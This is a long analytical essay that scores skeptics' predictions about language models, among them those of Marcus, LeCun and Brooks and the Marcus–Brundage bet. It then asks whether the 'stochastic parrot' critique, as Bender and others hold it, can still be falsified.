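ARC-AGI-2 refined the original claim by keeping the same format and testing whether models that could combine a few rules could combine more. ARC-AGI-3 added exploring and choosing goals, which the 2019 puzzles did not involve, so a model could fail it and still be good at learning rules from examples. Its launch paper calls the gap between AI and human-level general intelligence "definitionally a moving target". A moving target makes sense for a series of benchmarks, but claiming that some gap always remains is different from claiming that models only fetch stored programs. The charge that critics move the goalposts is fair to the extent that people treat these claims as the same.

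*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that a definition tied so closely to one kind of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that puzzle. If so, Astra's success is weaker evidence of general learning than it appears, and five years of failure by earlier models were also weaker evidence against it.

ARC Prize calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. ARC Prize is considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and self-improvement. In December 2024 Chollet wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Most people would not find open-ended innovation easy, so a benchmark for it could not show that such tasks still exist.

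## Critics' predictions about the next model, scored

Chollet gave a number in his forecast for o3 on ARC-AGI-2, so anyone could check it. Few critics of language models have been so specific, but several have put predictions on record. Gary Marcus has made the most, and has been writing since 2020 about what the next model will get wrong. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, has made bolder predictions, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks has dated his more clearly.

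### Prompts that broke GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2020 Marcus published simple prompts that GPT-2 continued badly. It completed "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole", and gave five as the total of two trophies and one more. He concluded that learning from text alone had so far failed despite huge amounts of data and computing power, and that it was time to consider other approaches. That August, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published similar failures by GPT-3. It wrote "You are now dead" after a prompt in which a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

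A list of a model's failures is a prediction only if the critic expects the next model to fail in the same way. Scott Alexander treated critics' lists as predictions in *My Bet* (2022) and argued that bigger models would fix most such mistakes within a year or two. He gave the same prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. By his count, it got five to seven of GPT-2's nine failures right, depending on how strict the marking was, and 4.5 of the six from the GPT-3 list. The half mark was for an answer in which a lawyer wears a bathing suit to court but admits that this is not normally appropriate. The formal bet was with a reader called Vitor, who doubted that image generators would overcome similar mistakes.

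Marcus replied, in a passage Scott Alexander quotes, that newer models were more likely to get any given example right but still lacked cognitive models of the world. He offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected them to find such failures. Both men thought that old failures would disappear and testers would find new ones, but they disagreed about whether testers would always be able to find more. Alexander gave a 66 per cent chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on such questions, and might, for example, beat a ten-year-old. He had tried Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, who scored 73 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3.

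In March 2023 a forum user gave GPT-4 all 15 prompts from Alexander's two tests and judged every answer correct. Others objected that the prompts had been on the web for years, and one suspected that OpenAI had included them in the training data on purpose. Someone then reworded a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well.

Plain recall is a poor explanation here. Marcus's articles included the wrong continuations, so a model that had memorised them should have repeated that the cranberry drinker dies. Alexander's post did include correct ones, but it appeared in 2022, and GPT-4's scores on coding problems suggest that most of its training data ended in September 2021. OpenAI could still have used the prompts in post-training, and a couple of rewordings is a very small test. Still, these failures were gone after three years, which counts against reading them as symptoms of a permanent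 defect.

### Seven predictions for GPT-4

On 25 December 2022, before GPT-4's release, Marcus, in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, made seven "dark predictions":

1. GPT-4 would make "a significant number" of stupid errors that are hard to foresee. It did, but Marcus gave no number that would have been too few.
2. Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would be unreliable. It would solve many items from older benchmarks but go wrong in longer and more complex cases.
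3. Hallucinations would be common and easy to induce. They were, although Marcus again gave no rate.
4. Programmers would not be able to feed its output reliably into other software, such as a database or virtual assistant.
5. It would not be a general intelligence. Without external aids, it could not beat Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, or drive a car reliably, or make a robot nearly as versatile as Rosie, the cartoon housekeeper.
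6. Aligning models with human values would remain an unsolved problem, and people would find concealed bias "within days or months". The deadline is a good feature, but almost any chatbot would meet it.
7. Language models would turn out to be only part of the solution. Within a decade, researchers would shift from scaling them up to combining them with other techniques, and historians in 2043 would agree.

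The prediction about reasoning is the best of these because it covered successes as well as failures. GPT-4 solved the old prompts but failed at long multiplications. Marcus also expected GPT-4 to occasionally answer medical questions with dangerous nonsense, which is again hard to score without a rate.

Marcus was right that programs couldn't rely on GPT-4's output, but the weakness lasted less than two years. In August 2024 OpenAI reported that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had followed complicated output formats less than 40 per cent of the time. A newer model managed 100 per cent, with the help of software that blocks any token that would break the format. Marcus's prediction also concerned whether the model understood the user, which a correct format doesn't guarantee. But the software that runs the ARC-AGI-3 games acts on a model's output at every move, and Axios' *"Welcome to the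 AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a company video in which Astra booked a tennis court while it formatted a contract, though the video doesn't show how often the model fails at such tasks.

The Diplomacy prediction should have been the easiest to settle because it specifies an opponent and a result, but nobody seems to have published a match between Cicero and an unaided GPT-4. The phrase "without external aids" is also open to dispute, since a program would have to give GPT-4 the state of the board and relay its moves.

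Marcus republished the list in 2025, shortly before GPT-5's release. He disclosed that he had replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" throughout and trimmed a few lines. One of the cuts was the passage about medical advice. Reusing the list is defensible, because a weakness that persists for two generations is more likely to be deep. But the predictions about "reliable" behaviour would have come true even if GPT-5 had made a tenth as many errors as GPT-4.

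Marcus also guaranteed that GPT-5 would blow minds and be a lot better than GPT-4. Two days after GPT-5's release, he called it "underwhelming" in *GPT-5* (Marcus, 2025). If that verdict is fair, this optimistic forecast was the one he got wrong.

### Who does the counting

Marcus has also published yearly lists of predictions. In March 2024 he predicted seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, no massive advance (either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one), price wars, little lasting advantage for any company, no robust solution to hallucinations, modest corporate adoption, and modest profits. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible qualification for o3. He admitted that he had been flatly wrong to doubt that investors would give OpenAI another large round.

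Oliver Habryka, whom Marcus had asked for a critique, gave the same list 3.25 out of 7. He wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which described 2024 better. He gave "7–10 GPT-4 level models" 0.35 because he counted over 20 models trained with about as much computing power as GPT-4. He gave the predictions about price wars and hallucinations a full point each, the lack of lasting advantages 0.8 and modest profits 0.1. Modest adoption got nothing. The lack of a massive advance also got nothing, because he regarded reasoning models as the biggest advance in years.

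Marcus called this "incredibly uncharitable". He had named GPT-5 as his yardstick when, he said, practically everybody expected it soon, and it had not come. In January 2024 forecasters on a prediction market gave a 76 per cent chance that GPT-5 would arrive before 2025, which supports his account. One way to score his prediction is −log₂ p, the measure of information used in compression, where p is the probability others gave the outcome. An outcome they thought 24 per cent likely scores about 2.1 bits, while a safe prediction at 95 per cent scores 0.07, so correctly predicting GPT-5's absence counts as much as about 28 safe predictions. But Marcus also wrote "no massive advance", which is hard to defend given the o3 results OpenAI announced that December.

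Marcus sorted his 25 predictions for 2025 by confidence, and later counted 16 of the 17 "high confidence" ones as correct. At least six of the 17 concern matters such as profits, regulation, lawsuits and power consumption, which have little to do with whether models understand anything. In three others, he predicted that unreliability, hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" would continue to "haunt" generative AI. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate whether he was overconfident or too cautious.

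Only one of the predictions about ability included a number. Gary Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks he had agreed on with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI forecasts every year, marked the prediction correct in *2025 in AI predictions*. She thought AI could perhaps pass a reading task, but not four of the ten.

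Taylor also found that most of the forecasts about 2025 in her sample had overestimated AI, though she warned that people who make striking short-term forecasts tend to be optimists. One forecaster predicted a score of 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test, but the best score she cites was 37.2. Elon Musk guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus (2026) points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk made a similar prediction in August 2026 for the end of 2027. Marcus did much better than these optimists, partly because "not yet" is usually the safer answer over a single year.

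### The 2026 list in December

Marcus's first prediction for 2026 was that general intelligence would not arrive that year or the next. He added that few people would publicly disagree, but by September several prominent people had. Information Age reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman spoke of an "AGI era" and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, said that "AGI has arrived". Marcus replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. ARC Prize, whose test Astra had nearly completed, also declined to call Astra general intelligence. The prediction still holds under any demanding definition, but Marcus overestimated how many people would agree with it.

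Brooks's prediction that domestic humanoid robots would be "all demo and very little product" looks right so far. In mid-2026, he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had demonstrated a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home, even in a laboratory.

The rest of the list is hard to score. Marcus wrote that work on world models and neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, would "escalate", but he gave no baseline. He predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of a bubble, but that valuations might rise before they fell, so neither a rise nor a fall in 2026 could refute him. He predicted that AI would become an issue in the midterm elections, but didn't define what would count as one. He also predicted that this list would do worse than the last.

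### The bet with Miles Brundage

The bet that Marcus and Brundage announced on 30 December 2024 is the best-specified prediction by any critic discussed here. If AI can perform at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. The tasks fall into three groups:

- Four are within reach of ordinary adults: following a new film, understanding a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations, and learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
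- Two require experts: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who isn't an expert.
- Four are at the limit of what people can do: writing Pulitzer-level books, writing Oscar-level screenplays, making Nobel-level discoveries, and translating proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check.

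Even if AI does all six tasks in the first two groups, Brundage still needs two of the hardest four. At these stakes, he needs about a 91 per cent chance of winning (20,000/22,000) to break even on average. If the tasks were independent and equally likely to succeed, each of the ten would need about an 89 per cent chance of success. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning.

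Under the terms, ten separate systems don't count, but some tailoring is allowed. Each task should require only modest resources, with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work as a guide. A jointly chosen panel decides, and it may count a task as feasible even if nobody has attempted it. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the mathematics task, the parties limited it to proofs that build on existing formal libraries and required success on 20 out of 20 papers.

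The panel has not ruled on any task, and a year remains. In comments on Astra from September 2026, quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten. He is a party to the bet, so his assessment is not neutral. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video-game task, but those games are small, and the task covers "almost any" game. The proof task looks closer than it did in 2024, given how much Lean code models now write. The outcome may depend on whether the judges accept a translation in which a step of the original argument has been replaced without notice, as happened in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code.

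Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence, not general intelligence. That complaint about the label is reasonable, since hardly any human could win both a Nobel prize and an Oscar. Marcus (2022) had also set a lower bar in a $100,000 bet he offered Musk, which required only three of five benchmarks. But Brundage accepted the new list, and both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, so Marcus can't easily reject that standard now.

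### LeCun's table and his formula

LeCun has made claims about all future language models, not just the next one. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that if you push a table with an object on it, the object will obviously move with the table. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn it.

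The prediction was clear, but it was wrong within about a year, when text-only chatbots began answering the question correctly. By then the interview had put the answer on the web, so his exact question is a weak test. But the early version of GPT-4 that placed a laptop on nine eggs could clearly predict, to some extent, what happens to objects that rest on other objects.

LeCun mistakenly looked for text that states the rule. Writers rarely state it, but they rely on it constantly, for instance when they describe somebody bumping into a table and the coffee spilling. A critic can still deny that a correct answer amounts to understanding. But LeCun claimed that the information is missing from text, and a model can't consistently answer correctly without it.

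In a talk in March 2023 he gave a mathematical argument. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token independently has a 1 per cent chance of making an answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer has about a 0.004 per cent chance of being correct. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this problem without a major redesign.

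Like the similar argument in "Faith and Fate", this fails once a model can correct its mistakes, because errors are then neither independent nor final. Suppose the model finds and repairs a share d of its errors before it answers. Only the others matter, so the formula becomes

P(correct) = (1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ.

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of a correct answer after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
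| 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

This version is still too simple, because a model that misses one mistake may build on it and make more. But it shows how much depends on whether the model corrects its mistakes. GPT-5's valid plan of 1,729 steps is a good check on the numbers. If each step had carried a 1% chance of an error that was never corrected, the chance of producing such a plan would have been about one in 35 million. Each step takes several tokens, so a 1% error rate per step would mean an even lower rate per token.

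LeCun's argument describes the chatbots of early 2023 fairly well, but it doesn't establish a permanent limit. Reasoning models still produce one token at a time, but developers have trained them to correct their own mistakes, and this further training is hard to call a major redesign.

At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use current language models as the central component of an AI system. The deadline is January 2030, though people may disagree by then about which component is central.

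### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a table of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has graded them every year since without changing the wording. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), "NET 2028" means that something will happen no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" that it will happen by then, and "NIML" that it won't happen before 2050, when he will be 95. He thinks he has been a little too optimistic overall, although readers in 2018 considered him a pessimist.

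Two of his predictions concern chatbots. He expected a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI to emerge between 2023 and 2027 from work already published. Language models did so within that period, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. He also expected that by 2025 people would be using a conversational agent that remembers long-term context and avoids repetitive patterns. He grants that ChatGPT avoids the patterns but thinks it lacks the memory, so by his own assessment this well-known sceptic was too optimistic.

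Brooks's predictions are much easier to grade than Marcus's because they have dates, but his scheme favors him. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the technology comes early, so it is correct even if nobody ever builds the technology. Brooks expects to mark his dates for humans on Mars as "not wrong" even though he now thinks they were wildly optimistic. In his 2026 update, he was also generous to the other side, relaxing his definition of a driverless taxi to include cars that remote staff can help, but he still judged that 50 American cities would not have them before 2028. The update settled seven predictions early and left 19 open.

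Brooks's newer prediction about language models is less exact. He predicts that in the decade to 2036, companies will surround them with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", but he does not say how much mechanism would be enough.

### Reliability and capability

The table lists predictions about how often models fail, then predictions about what they can't do, and finally Brooks's forecasts about the field.

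| Date | Prediction | Threshold | Outcome | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 | GPT-4 will make many stupid errors | None | Correct | Marcus |
| Dec 2022 | GPT-4 will often hallucinate | None | Correct | Marcus |
| Mar 2024 | No robust solution to hallucinations in 2024 | None | Correct | Marcus, Habryka |
| Dec 2022 | Other programs can't rely on GPT-4's output | None | Correct at first; newer models solved the format problem in 2024 | OpenAI, for format only |
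| 2020 | Failing prompts for GPT-2 and GPT-3, read as a forecast | 15 prompts | GPT-4 answered all 15 | A forum user |
| Jan 2022 | No text-trained model will know that objects move with a table | One correct model | Wrong | No formal scorer |
| Dec 2022 | GPT-4 can't beat Cicero unaided | One match | Apparently never played | Nobody |
| Mar 2023 | Accuracy falls as (1 − e)ⁿ, with no fix short of a redesign | None for e | Wrong for reasoning models | No formal scorer |
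| Mar 2024 | No massive advance in 2024 | Release of GPT-5 | No GPT-5, but o1 and o3 | Marcus: right; Habryka: wrong |
| Dec 2024 | No system will do more than 4 of the 10 tasks in 2025 | 4 tasks | Correct | Taylor, Marcus |
| Dec 2024 | AI will do fewer than 8 of the 10 tasks by the end of 2027 | 8 tasks | Open | Agreed panel |
| Jan 2018 | A "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027 | General agreement | Correct | Brooks |
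| Jan 2018 | A chatbot with long-term context in use by 2025 | None | Too optimistic | Brooks |

Critics did well when they predicted that models would be unreliable and badly whenever they said that a model could never do something. This is partly because a few failures are enough to confirm that a model is unreliable, while a single success refutes the claim that it can't do a task. A chatbot that answers a million questions a day and gets 99.9 per cent right still makes a thousand mistakes that critics can cite. LeCun's record therefore looks worse than Marcus's partly because LeCun made riskier predictions.

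The correct predictions about reliability matter to anyone who uses these systems, but they are weak evidence that models only imitate, because a careless reasoner also makes mistakes. For stronger evidence, critics would need to state an error rate in advance and compare it with people's. In September 2026 the AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. His prediction sets a human standard, but it is unlikely to be proved wrong because it doesn't list the tasks.

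The Brundage bet tests ability and reliability together, which could make the final count contentious. Suppose a model writes excellent legal briefs but invents a case in 2 per cent of them. If the judges read 20 briefs, there is a 67 per cent chance that they find no invented cases. If they read 100, the chance falls to 13 per cent. The terms set the sample size for the mathematics task but not for the briefs.

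## Whether the critique became unfalsifiable

Critics said models would never do several things that models later did, but few critics have given up the view that models don't understand. Defenders of language models often conclude that no result could change the critics' minds. They say that whenever a model did something that a version of the critique had ruled out, critics redefined "understanding" or "reasoning" so that the model still lacked it.

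### Keeping the conclusion

The pattern behind this charge has three steps:

1. A critic argues that models lack understanding and that a certain task requires it, so models will fail at the task.
2. A model does the task.
3. The critic concludes that the task never required understanding.

The critic can take the last step without contradiction by dropping the premise that the task requires understanding and keeping the claim that language models lack it. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), for example, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When chess computers caught up with the best players in the 1990s, he decided that chess needed less thought than he had believed. He had independent evidence for this, because those computers searched enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing except play chess. The step is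 suspect when the only evidence that a task doesn't need understanding is that a language model has done it.

In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), Bender and colleagues write that models do well on tests of language understanding without understanding anything, and that researchers can show this by removing accidental clues from the test data, such as a word that happens to occur more often in correct answers. They ask what anyone learns if a model can "cheat its way through tests meant to require language understanding". That was a fair question about tests that contained such clues, but they don't explain what it would mean if a model passed after researchers had removed them.

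Probability theory gives an answer. Let H be the claim that the model doesn't understand, and F the result that it fails the altered test. Then

P(H) = P(H | F) P(F) + P(H | not F) P(not F).

Suppose a critic is 70 per cent confident in the hypothesis H and thinks a model is equally likely to pass or fail a test. If a failure would raise the critic's confidence to 90 per cent, a pass must lower it to 50. If a pass would leave it at 70 per cent, a failure must too, so the test provides no evidence about H.

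### Popper's standard and Lakatos's

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a claim belongs to empirical science only if it rules out some possible observation. "All swans are white", for example, rules out a black swan. He did not dismiss claims that fail this test, such as definitions and moral judgements, as meaningless. He also saw that people can protect any theory by changing its definitions, and proposed accepting such a change only if the theory then rules out more than before.

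Imre Lakatos thought scientists are often right to keep a promising theory despite some failures, so he judged a series of theories together. Supporters of such a series keep the core claims fixed and revise the assumptions around them. Lakatos called the series progressive if the revisions lead to new predictions, some of which are confirmed, and degenerating if the revisions only account for failures already found.

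Astronomy provides examples of both a successful and a failed attempt to protect a theory by predicting something new. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and worked out where to look, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that spot. He later proposed another unknown planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it.

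The core claim of the mimicry critique is that language models don't understand, and the surrounding assumptions are about which tasks require understanding. The table applies both standards.

| Version | Result it ruled out | Later revision or new prediction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone can't give a model meaning, defined as a link to intents | None | Models trained on images have "thin" access to meaning; predicts nothing new | Not empirical |
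| Addition requires access to a world of numbers | A text-only model that adds | None | Refuted |
| Models stitch text together haphazardly | Skilful combinations that the training data lack | Output is a "remix"; predicts nothing new | Weakened; "remix" is not empirical until someone defines the pieces |
| A chatbot is a blurred copy of the web | Output good enough to train the next model | None | Weakened |
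| Models learn shortcuts and no world model | Internal states that represent a domain and steer the output | Models fail when forced off familiar routes; true of some taxi models | Refuted in its strongest form; open for chatbots |
| Models recite | Success after a rule change | Accuracy depends on how probable the answer is; true of GPT-4 and o1 | Pure recitation refuted; the probability effect open for newer models |
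| Models imitate reasoning | Valid plans for problems with disguised names | Accuracy collapses as puzzles grow; newer models got much further | Weakened |
| Models only fetch stored programs unless they adapt as they work | High scores on unfamiliar puzzles without adapting | Reasoning models fail in unfamiliar domains; GPT-6 Astra did not | Original open; revision weakened |
| Errors pile up with every token | Long correct answers without a major redesign | None | Refuted for reasoning models |

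Evidence could refute most of these versions of the critique, and some were wrong. No result can refute the critique as a whole, because someone can always add another version, but that is true of any family of views.

By Lakatos's standard, whether the critique progressed depends on who revised it. McCoy and colleagues derived a new effect from the training task, then found it in GPT-4 and again in o1. That is progress, although it doesn't establish the critique's core claim, since a system that understood something could still be biased toward likely text. Bender made less progress when she called the output a remix and the access to meaning thin, because these revisions accommodated results that others had raised against her without predicting new ones.

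### Whether a description can be wrong

In a May 2026 post, "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions", Bender wrote that "stochastic parrot" is a description and not an empirical hypothesis, so it makes no sense to call it disproved or unfalsifiable. Bender (2024) had explained that she and her co-authors coined the phrase "to evoke" the way models put text together.

She is partly right. A metaphor draws attention to a likeness, and one can reasonably ask, without designing an experiment, whether it helps or misleads. Some of the description is also true by construction, since developers train language models to predict text and the models use probabilities.

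A description can be checked and found inaccurate. The word "haphazardly" describes how a model combines pieces of text, and it fits badly with what later models have done.

The paragraph that ends with the parrot definition opens with a bolder claim. Bender and colleagues write there that nothing a language model produces is grounded in "any model of the world", in an intention to communicate, or in an idea of what the reader is thinking. Salvaggio (2026), who writes the newsletter Cybernetic Forests, went through the passage sentence by sentence in October and treated the denial of a world model as separate from the claim about intent. He allowed that a language model might have a model of its own closed world, made of patterns in text. He also stressed that the sentence concerns what the text is grounded in, not everything the system contains.

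The word "any" makes this claim easy to refute, because one exception is enough. Othello-GPT, which learned only from strings of moves, is an exception on an ordinary reading of the words. Editing its internal model of the board changed its next moves, so its output depended on that model. Salvaggio's distinction between the text and the system therefore doesn't remove the exception.

The 2021 argument for the claim is weak too. Bender and colleagues reason that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is some reason to doubt that a model has intentions or imagines a reader, but not that it models the world, because one can learn a lot about the weather from thermometer readings that nobody meant as a message.

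A defender could reply that "grounded" here means that the words refer to real things, which no experiment on Othello-GPT can settle. That reading is legitimate, but it makes the clause a restatement of the 2020 definition of meaning and gives no reason to expect that a model will fail at anything. If the clause is instead a claim about internal structure, it is empirical, and it is false as a universal statement.

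Salvaggio finds it hardest to accept the claim that a language model's text isn't based on any model of the reader's state of mind, because companies use human ratings to fit the text to an imagined reader. This claim can also be tested. Researchers could tell a model that a reader holds a particular false belief, then check whether the model's explanation addresses that belief and whether altering its internal representation of the belief changes the explanation.

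Bender also still makes flat factual denials. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), a February interview, she says language models only manipulate form. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), published in November, she says readers imagine a mind behind the text, and that in this case the mind does not exist. She may be right that it doesn't exist, but she could also be wrong.

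Bender's *Media* page lists a Le Monde interview headlined "Chatbots are like parrots, they repeat without understanding". Editors usually write headlines, so the wording may not be hers, and it conflicts with her reply that models remix and do not copy. But many readers have seen the phrase in this form, as a statement about what chatbots do, and they can reasonably ask whether it is true.

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) avoid the language of success and failure altogether. They object to human terms for these systems and write that "AI" doesn't make "mistakes" and doesn't actually answer questions. One can hold this view consistently, but if a wrong answer isn't a mistake, it can't be evidence of poor reasoning, just as a right answer can't be evidence of good reasoning. Hallucinations would still be a good reason not to rely on a chatbot, but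 they would no longer support the claim that it lacks understanding.

People often ask Bender how they can know that she isn't a stochastic parrot herself. She wrote in 2024 that she won't have conversations with people who don't take her humanity as given. Her refusal is understandable, since the question is insulting. But one can ask, without doubting anybody's humanity, what difference in behaviour the phrase "stochastic parrot" is supposed to explain. If there is none, the phrase can't be used to predict what models will fail to do.

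### Separating the model from the product

Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 paper (not the Melanie Mitchell who wrote about world models), gave a different answer in a March 2026 post arguing that AI is not a stochastic parrot. She applied the phrase to language models but not to the AI systems that companies build around them. She wrote that a language model parrots smaller spans of its training text, chosen because they are likely to come next, rather than playing the text back word for word.

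Her distinction has some basis in the original paper, which mentions language models deployed within larger systems that steer their output. It also corrects the common mistake of crediting the language model with information from elsewhere in the system. When a chatbot looks up a train in a live timetable and reports that it has left, that information comes from the timetable, not from the language model's training.

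The distinction between a language model and an "AI system" works well for search engines, calculators and other tools, because the model can be tested without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of its planning problems without any tools. The distinction works less well for post-training, which changes the model's own parameters. If reinforcement learning turns a language model into an "AI system", the parrot claim covers only base models, which few people use. Otherwise, the trained model's results bear on the claim.

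Even base models may be a problem for the critique. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (preprint, September 2026) reports tests with tasks modelled on invented languages, where following the meaning of an instruction conflicts with familiar text patterns. Most models followed most of the rules, and at least one model clearly followed each rule. The preprint concludes that a strong form of the parrot claim fails "even for base-model LLMs". It also suggests, much as McCoy and colleagues found, that next-token prediction ties models too closely to the surface of language. These results count against the idea that models only follow familiar patterns, but Bender can still say that following a rule isn't meaning as she defines it.

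Other critics have openly changed the metaphor. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that the parrot no longer fits reasoning models, because they gain information from their own output and parrots don't. The paper keeps the complaint that the models lack grounding in the real world, and adds that the parrot image might weaken the demand for regulation. That is a reason to choose another image, but it isn't evidence about how the models work.

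Salvaggio (2026) compared AI agents to a flock in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*. Agents carry out tasks in several steps, often by writing and running code. A passage quoted by Downes, a commentator on learning technology, describes the flock as stacked parrots that compete with or depend on one another, with "cascading and uncontrollable results".

In *On Flocks*, Salvaggio explains why he moved away from the parrot metaphor when writing about agents. People often stopped listening once they heard the phrase, he was unsure how far the flock extended the metaphor after Mitchell's post, and he doubted that he was the right person to defend Bender's work. He cites no test result among these reasons, and he still agrees with the parrot description. He argues that serious criticism never depended on the systems being useless, because it covers issues such as accountability,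 labour and environmental impact.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a working coding agent refutes all criticism of AI, but not to those who used the parrot claim to predict that agents wouldn't work. Bender read one phrase in Salvaggio's article as implying that models can do something that "we (the SP authors) deny", and asked him what he thought models could do. Salvaggio replied that they generate text, code or images, and sometimes give people what they ask for, but neither he nor Bender named a task that would settle the matter.

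The flock metaphor could still lead to new predictions. *Stochastic flock* (2026) objects that the metaphor is factually wrong about some agent systems, because a flock has no leader and those systems have software that coordinates the agents. Salvaggio also lists compounding technical failures among the risks. If he means that groups of agents make more errors than single agents, the evidence so far is mixed. Two copies of Gemini taking turns at the Tower of Hanoi did worse than one, but a procedure that repeated each request and counted votes completed a million moves without an error.

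### Seven claims under one name

The argument rarely gets settled, partly because "stochastic parrot" stands for several claims. In a 2026 LessWrong post, the researcher David Manheim distinguishes seven claims and gives a verdict on each. The journalist Jesse Singal recommends the post in *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*.

| Manheim's name for it | Claim | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
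| Markovian | The model only follows statistics about which token comes after which | Refuted |
| Unreasoning | It lacks the kind of internal process that counts as reasoning | Hard to defend as a general empirical claim |
| Optimization-artifact | Its apparent reasoning is a brittle product of training and will fail on unfamiliar problems | The most clearly testable; badly weakened |
| Frozen knowledge | It can't update its beliefs, because its parameters are fixed after training | Fails, at least by now |
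| Social normative | Reasoning requires being answerable to other people | Defensible, but about social status and not ability |
| Teleological | It has no goals of its own | Refuted if empirical |
| Spiritual | It lacks consciousness, a soul or something else that can't be computed | No ability could refute it |

The list is useful, but it has no separate entry for the claim that words need a connection to things outside language, which is the centre of the 2020 argument. The Markovian claim also fits the 2021 paper poorly, because that paper contrasts transformers with n-gram models, which use only a few words of context. The social claim is easier to check than it looks. Bender and colleagues suggest asking whether a system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A contract or a court ruling could settle that, and a company could accept liability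 for its chatbot's statements without changing the model.

Manheim calls the critics a "conflationary alliance", a term he takes from Andrew Critch for people who share a phrase but mean different things by it. He argues that critics who lose on one claim can move to another without acknowledging it, though he allows that they may not do this on purpose.

Different people mostly held different versions of the critique. Chiang stated one analogy and the condition for dropping it. Chollet publicly called o3 a breakthrough, although ARC Prize then tested a broader claim. Kambhampati's group reported that o1-preview had solved disguised problems on which earlier models had scored zero. Evidence from Othello-GPT that counts against Melanie Mitchell's and Marcus's suspicions doesn't require Chiang to give up anything. Even the parrot paper's co-authors disagree with one another. One of them, Margaret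 Mitchell, has opposed fully autonomous agents on safety grounds, which would make little sense if she thought they could do nothing.

LeCun comes closer to the pattern of switching arguments. He argued in 2022 that text lacks the information needed to predict what happens to objects on a table, and in 2023 that errors accumulate with every token a model generates. But these arguments are compatible, so he may have held both all along.

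Bender is the clearest case. In 2020 she and Koller said that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". In 2026 she described the parrot phrase as something no result could disprove. Her central claim about form and meaning hardly changed, but her inferences from it did, and she acknowledged part of that change when she granted that image-trained models have thin access to meaning. Manheim's charge therefore partly fits her, but it is unfair to the critics as a group.

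The charge fits many of the people who quote the critics better than it fits the critics. Salvaggio was answering an article by Dan Kagan-Kans, who complains that much of the intellectual left considers questions about AI's capabilities settled because of the parrot idea. A reader who takes a definition of meaning as proof that agents can't write software has moved from a claim about meaning to a claim about capability, whether or not any critic told them to.

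### "Only numbers"

The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* describes a public debate between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck. The museum asked whether chatbots really understand or are "just a mass of data and calculations that simulates true understanding". The headline of the El País interview similarly contrasts a mind behind the text with "only numbers".

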